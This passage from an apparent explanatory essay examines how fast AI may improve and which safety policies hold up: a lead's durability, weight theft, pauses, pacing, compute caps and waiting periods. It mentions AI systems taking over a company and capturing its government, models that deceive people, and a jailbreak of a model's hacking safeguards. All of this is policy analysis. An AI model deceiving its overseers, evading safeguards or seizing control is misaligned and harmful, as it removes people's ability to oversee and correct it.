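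The table shows what this reasoning implies for a six-month lead. The last column gives the time rivals would need to make the progress that takes six months at the ordinary pace.

| Pace of progress | What a six-month lead is worth | Time for rivals to make up half a year of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | half a year of ordinary progress | six months |
| 4 times | two years | six and a half weeks |
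| 10 times | five years | 18 days |

By this measure, a six-month lead equals 30 years of progress only if progress runs at 60 times the ordinary pace. At 10 to 100 times the pace, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years, not the 15 to 150 given in Kokotajlo's post. If progress is now twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, six months are worth one year. A modest lead could still matter a great deal in a field such as hacking, where a single new model can consistently succeed at tasks that earlier models consistently failed.

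The last column shows a mistake that Kokotajlo later found in the argument and explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A company can keep its lead in ideas while its lead in time shrinks. Suppose a company already knows everything its rivals will discover in the next six months. If public discoveries then make everyone's research ten times as fast, the rivals will catch up on those ideas in 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the company would need secret ideas worth five years of progress at the old speed. Kokotajlo compares the companies to two cars that a strong wind pushes along a road. The distance between them may grow slightly, but the second car follows the first by less and less time.

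The correction matters less if the leader's progress comes from its own research. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be doing enough. A company whose best unreleased models do much of its research is closer to this case than one that relies on published ideas, and leading developers are moving toward using their models this way.

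Whether such a lead lasts also depends on how well the company keeps its secrets. Britain tried and failed to stop early industrial technology from leaving the country. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, though, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, which would make leads easier to keep than in the past.

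However, AI may be easier to steal than the atomic bomb was. A spy who copied the bomb's design still had to find uranium and build factories, but someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished model and needs only chips to run it. Rivals can also hire a company's staff and study its products. Some developers publish their weights, which gives everyone else a strong starting point, so a lead in a skill such as hacking may not last. None of this helps rivals much with a model they don't know exists, or with research that a company's AI is already using to build its next model.

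Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but thought this less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company could gain control of its government without fighting it, through lobbying, activism and some illegal methods, all with the help of AI. Kokotajlo usually imagines that AI systems have already taken over the company by then.

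## Which safety plans hold up when the speed is unknown?

Governments and companies have to choose precautions before they know how fast AI will improve, and losing control of AI over decades calls for different precautions than losing it within months. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence can't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback. He had not seen any plan that would make a good outcome likely if someone built superintelligence in 2027.

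### Six strategies on three paths

Growth could stay gradual. It could be gradual until AI takes over AI research and then explode. Or it could be abrupt, which can now only mean a jump from today's systems to vastly stronger ones with little in between, because AI has already changed software and mathematics.

| Strategy | Gradual throughout | Gradual, then explosive | Abrupt from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
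| Solving alignment before building | Poor: researchers give up years of lessons from weaker systems | Good: the methods have to be ready before research outruns people | Best: nobody gets to test a method first |
| Outside evaluation | Good: testers can examine each model and improve their tests | Good at first: later, models change faster than reviewers can work | Poor: the dangerous model may act before a reviewer sees it |
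| Resilience and defense | Good: defenders can repair weaknesses as new threats appear | Fair: only defenses in place before the explosion count | Poor: defenders don't know what to expect, though backups still help |
| International agreement | Fair: countries have time to negotiate, but no emergency forces a deal | Good if countries sign early: verification takes years to build | Poor: countries would have to sign before seeing the danger |
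| Slowing or pausing | Poor: it delays benefits, and institutions may be keeping up anyway | Best: it adds time just before people need it most | Fair: it works only if it starts before the jump, and nothing signals when |
| Relying on one leading project | Poor: rivals stay close, so the leader has little room for caution | Risky: the leader's advantage grows as outsiders lose sight of its work | Risky: everything depends on one project's judgment |

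The middle path is the hardest to plan for because some strategies, such as outside assessments, work well in its first stage and fail in its second. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. If research ran at ten times its normal pace, those 11 weeks would contain about two years' worth of progress, and the report would describe models the company had long since replaced.

Speed also determines which work can help in time. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that in many scenarios, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months, and that most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on things that can't help that soon. Jurkovic recommends that they press the companies directly or lobby California, and thinks lobbying the federal government would make sense mainly after an incident about ten times as severe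 as the Hugging Face break-in. This is good advice if the forecast is right. If growth stays gradual, people who follow it will have dropped slower projects that would have helped, such as training new researchers.

### How likely does an explosion have to be?

The usual argument for preparing anyway is that governments may never be able to correct the mistake of being unprepared for an explosion. If they prepare and no explosion comes, they delay some benefits and pass some useless rules, which they can repeal. Even a fairly small probability of an explosion could therefore justify preparing.

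To see how small, suppose that preparing is as bad as a 2% chance of permanently losing control of AI, whether or not an explosion comes. If one does come, the chance of losing control is 50% without preparation and 30% with it. The 50% figure matches Christiano's estimate of the chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, as reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The other figures are invented, and the example ignores the risk of losing control gradually.

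If the probability of an explosion is *p*, the expected losses are:

without preparation: 50*p*

with preparation: 2 + 30*p*

The two expected losses are equal when *p* is 10%, and preparing is better when *p* is higher. Erdil gave Patel odds of about 20% and Kokotajlo gave him odds of over 50%, so in this example both should prepare, even though they disagree about the speed. Preparing reduces the expected loss from 10 points to 8 at 20%, and from 25 to 17 at 50%.

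The result changes if preparation costs more or works less well:

| Cost of preparing | Reduction in the chance of losing control | Prepare if an explosion is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20 percentage points | 10% |
| 2 points | 5 percentage points | 40% |
| 10 points | 20 percentage points | 50% |
| 10 points | 5 percentage points | no probability is high enough |

In the second row, Kokotajlo would prepare but Erdil would not. In the last row, neither should prepare, so the asymmetry can't justify every restriction that someone calls a precaution. It favors measures that sacrifice little and measures that are effective, but people still have to identify them.

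One measure that requires little sacrifice is to develop ways to slow AI down without using them yet. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build such tools. The letter did not ask any company to slow down at that time, and according to Fortune (2026), many signers don't want a pause.

Caution can also do irreversible harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine, a year's delay means deaths that a later change of policy can't undo.

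Early restrictions can also be poorly designed. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball for now opposes safety standards for self-improving AI because he doubts policymakers could design them well. He also expects advanced AI to change which standards are possible and which are desirable.

An episode in June 2026 supports this worry. The US government had forced Anthropic to take its model Fable offline, and said the model could return once Anthropic fixed a "jailbreak", a way around its safeguards against hacking. According to *AI #173*, no company could meet that condition, because the skill of writing secure code can't be separated that finely from the skill of attacking it. Anthropic's only options were to stop blocking such requests or to remove much of Fable's ability to program. A restriction like this has large drawbacks and removes little risk, which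 puts it near the bottom row of the table.

### Would a pause make later growth more abrupt?

The best-known argument against slowing down is that it would make takeoff faster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many people at the company considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning for this view. Its two authors didn't work at OpenAI and weren't fully convinced by it.

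Some people argue that a slow takeoff without jumps is safer because safety methods and laws can keep up. They grant that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but think a slow takeoff is more likely if AI arrives soon. When they made this argument, only a handful of companies were at the frontier. All were Western and most took the risks seriously, so they could coordinate more easily than a larger group could later. There was also less of a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power that a developer could suddenly exploit.

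The next premise is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Researchers learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones, and regulators mostly respond to things that have already happened. On this view, reaching powerful AI sooner can be worthwhile if it gives people more time once it is here. The argument also requires that people can get through such a takeoff safely, which the authors say is the part they understand least.

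#### How an overhang builds up

Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Suppose a developer's computing power grows at that rate and governments ban larger training runs for two years, but chip factories keep working. When the ban ends, the developer can immediately train a model with 16 times as much compute as before. Without the ban, it would have released an intermediate model, and people would have had time to learn from it. If researchers also kept making training three times as efficient each year, effective compute would jump by a factor of 144.

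The size of the jump therefore depends on what the pause covers. If it also stops work on algorithms, the factor falls from 144 to 16. If it stops chip production too, little would accumulate during the pause. One commenter on the post thought chip factories would be easier to coordinate than software companies, because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, where a few participants could slow everyone down.

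Another commenter guessed that hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to progress, in which case pausing gains six months now but loses three months later. The pause would be worthwhile unless the later months are more than twice as valuable as the earlier ones. The commenter who favored coordinating chip factories thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it, which would make the pause a very bad trade.

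A further objection was that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. The person who raised it still favored going fast, using invented odds for two possible worlds. In the first, a fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard, and humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies speed up and 1% if they don't. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and speeding up raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% if companies speed up and 3% if they don't.

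With these odds, holding back is better only for someone at least 98% sure of living in the first world. If holding back gave that world a 20% chance instead of 1%, the required confidence would fall to 69%. The result mostly reflects the author's belief that slowing down does almost nothing when alignment is hard, which is one of the main points in dispute.

#### The same premise, three years later

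Supporters of slowing down now use OpenAI's old premise about the value of time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. Today's models can do these things, and researchers can learn a great deal from them. Amodei thinks even another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to improve alignment.

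If takeoff has begun, slowing down adds the kind of time that the 2023 argument was meant to save for later. The case for easy coordination has also weakened, because China now has strong AI developers. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Altman himself responded favorably to Amodei's essay. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

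Opponents can still argue that the best time to slow down is later, when AI can do more of the safety research itself. But by then people might not be able to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, relays Christiano's warning that leading companies protect their models and discoveries so badly that a foreign rival could steal them. If a company then stopped developing its AI because it found it too dangerous, someone else might continue.

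Many people now prefer "pacing", which means slowing progress without stopping it. New models keep arriving, so people keep learning from them and less of an overhang builds up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, and compares pacing to flattening a curve. But he says nobody knows what pacing means in practice.

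### What the proposals of 2026 assume

The most ambitious proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group published it in July, but by November its members expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would leave far less time for negotiation than the scenario allowed. Lifland and colleagues now want the whole industry to pause first, with an international agreement to follow.

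#### Limiting compute for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests a first step that doesn't require a treaty. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then shift compute away from making models more capable and toward serving customers and doing safety research. In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers.

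The authors roughly estimate that a cap of 15% on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this delay is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to set up something more durable. Otherwise, the company in the example could more than quadruple its research compute on the day the cap ended, which is the overhang problem again. The disclosures would be useful however fast AI progresses, since they would also help settle how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra compute.

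#### Christiano's conditional pause

Christiano, who has joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms now. He told Patel that the pause should last until companies can secure their models' weights and research secrets. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate of the risk for 2027.

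He assumes that an explosion could begin within a year. But the pause ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date, and the work it calls for would be useful however AI capabilities grow. Better security, for example, makes it harder for criminals to steal a model even if growth stays gradual. The plan's main weakness is that companies could disagree about whether they had met the condition, just as they disagree about capability thresholds.

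#### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's September plan has three steps. Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that those supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

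In November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but proposed a legal speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without people taking part or understanding what is happening.

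A fixed waiting period has the advantage of holding back more progress when research is faster. A 60-day wait holds back two months of progress at the ordinary pace, but would hold back about 20 months' worth if research ran ten times as fast. It would delay later milestones by much less than that, because companies would keep working with the models they already have. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 60-day rule would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days and would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout takeoff. These estimates are medians from a very uncertain model.

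*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) finds deployment delays about as good as a compute cap, or slightly worse, and favors combining the two. The cap slows research immediately, while the delay has more effect in the long term.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. If they are right, a ban limited to fully closed loops would disrupt very little, because companies would keep people involved anyway. A ban on all AI assistance would be very disruptive, since AI already writes much of the companies' code. Lawmakers would have to draw a line between the two, and Amodei admits that the activities form a broad spectrum.

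### What the US government has chosen

An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says that the order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but that the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models has made it a licensing system in practice.

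Giving the government access to models before release suits a gradual path, where developers sell their best models and the main danger is what customers do with them. Thirty days of access could be enough to test for hacking or biological risks and warn the people who need to prepare. On an explosive path, the most important models might never go on sale. A company could use one model to build the next without releasing either, so there would be no release date to determine when the government gets access.

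Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence" in September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and having the companies police themselves. Audits inside companies could cover models that are never sold, but a voluntary accord can't force a company to stop.

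International agreement looks more distant. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president refused in early October, although the White House had recently taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Whether the United States can slow down alone depends on how much time safety requires. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the country can, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and computing power matters more as AI does more of the research. That advantage could shrink if export controls on chips fail, or if China pools its computing power and American companies don't. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that a US slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American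 models to copy or steal.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. If so, domestic limits can allow time to negotiate a treaty but can't replace one. If Amodei is right that a year or two of slowdown would help a great deal, the United States could get much of the benefit without waiting for China to agree.
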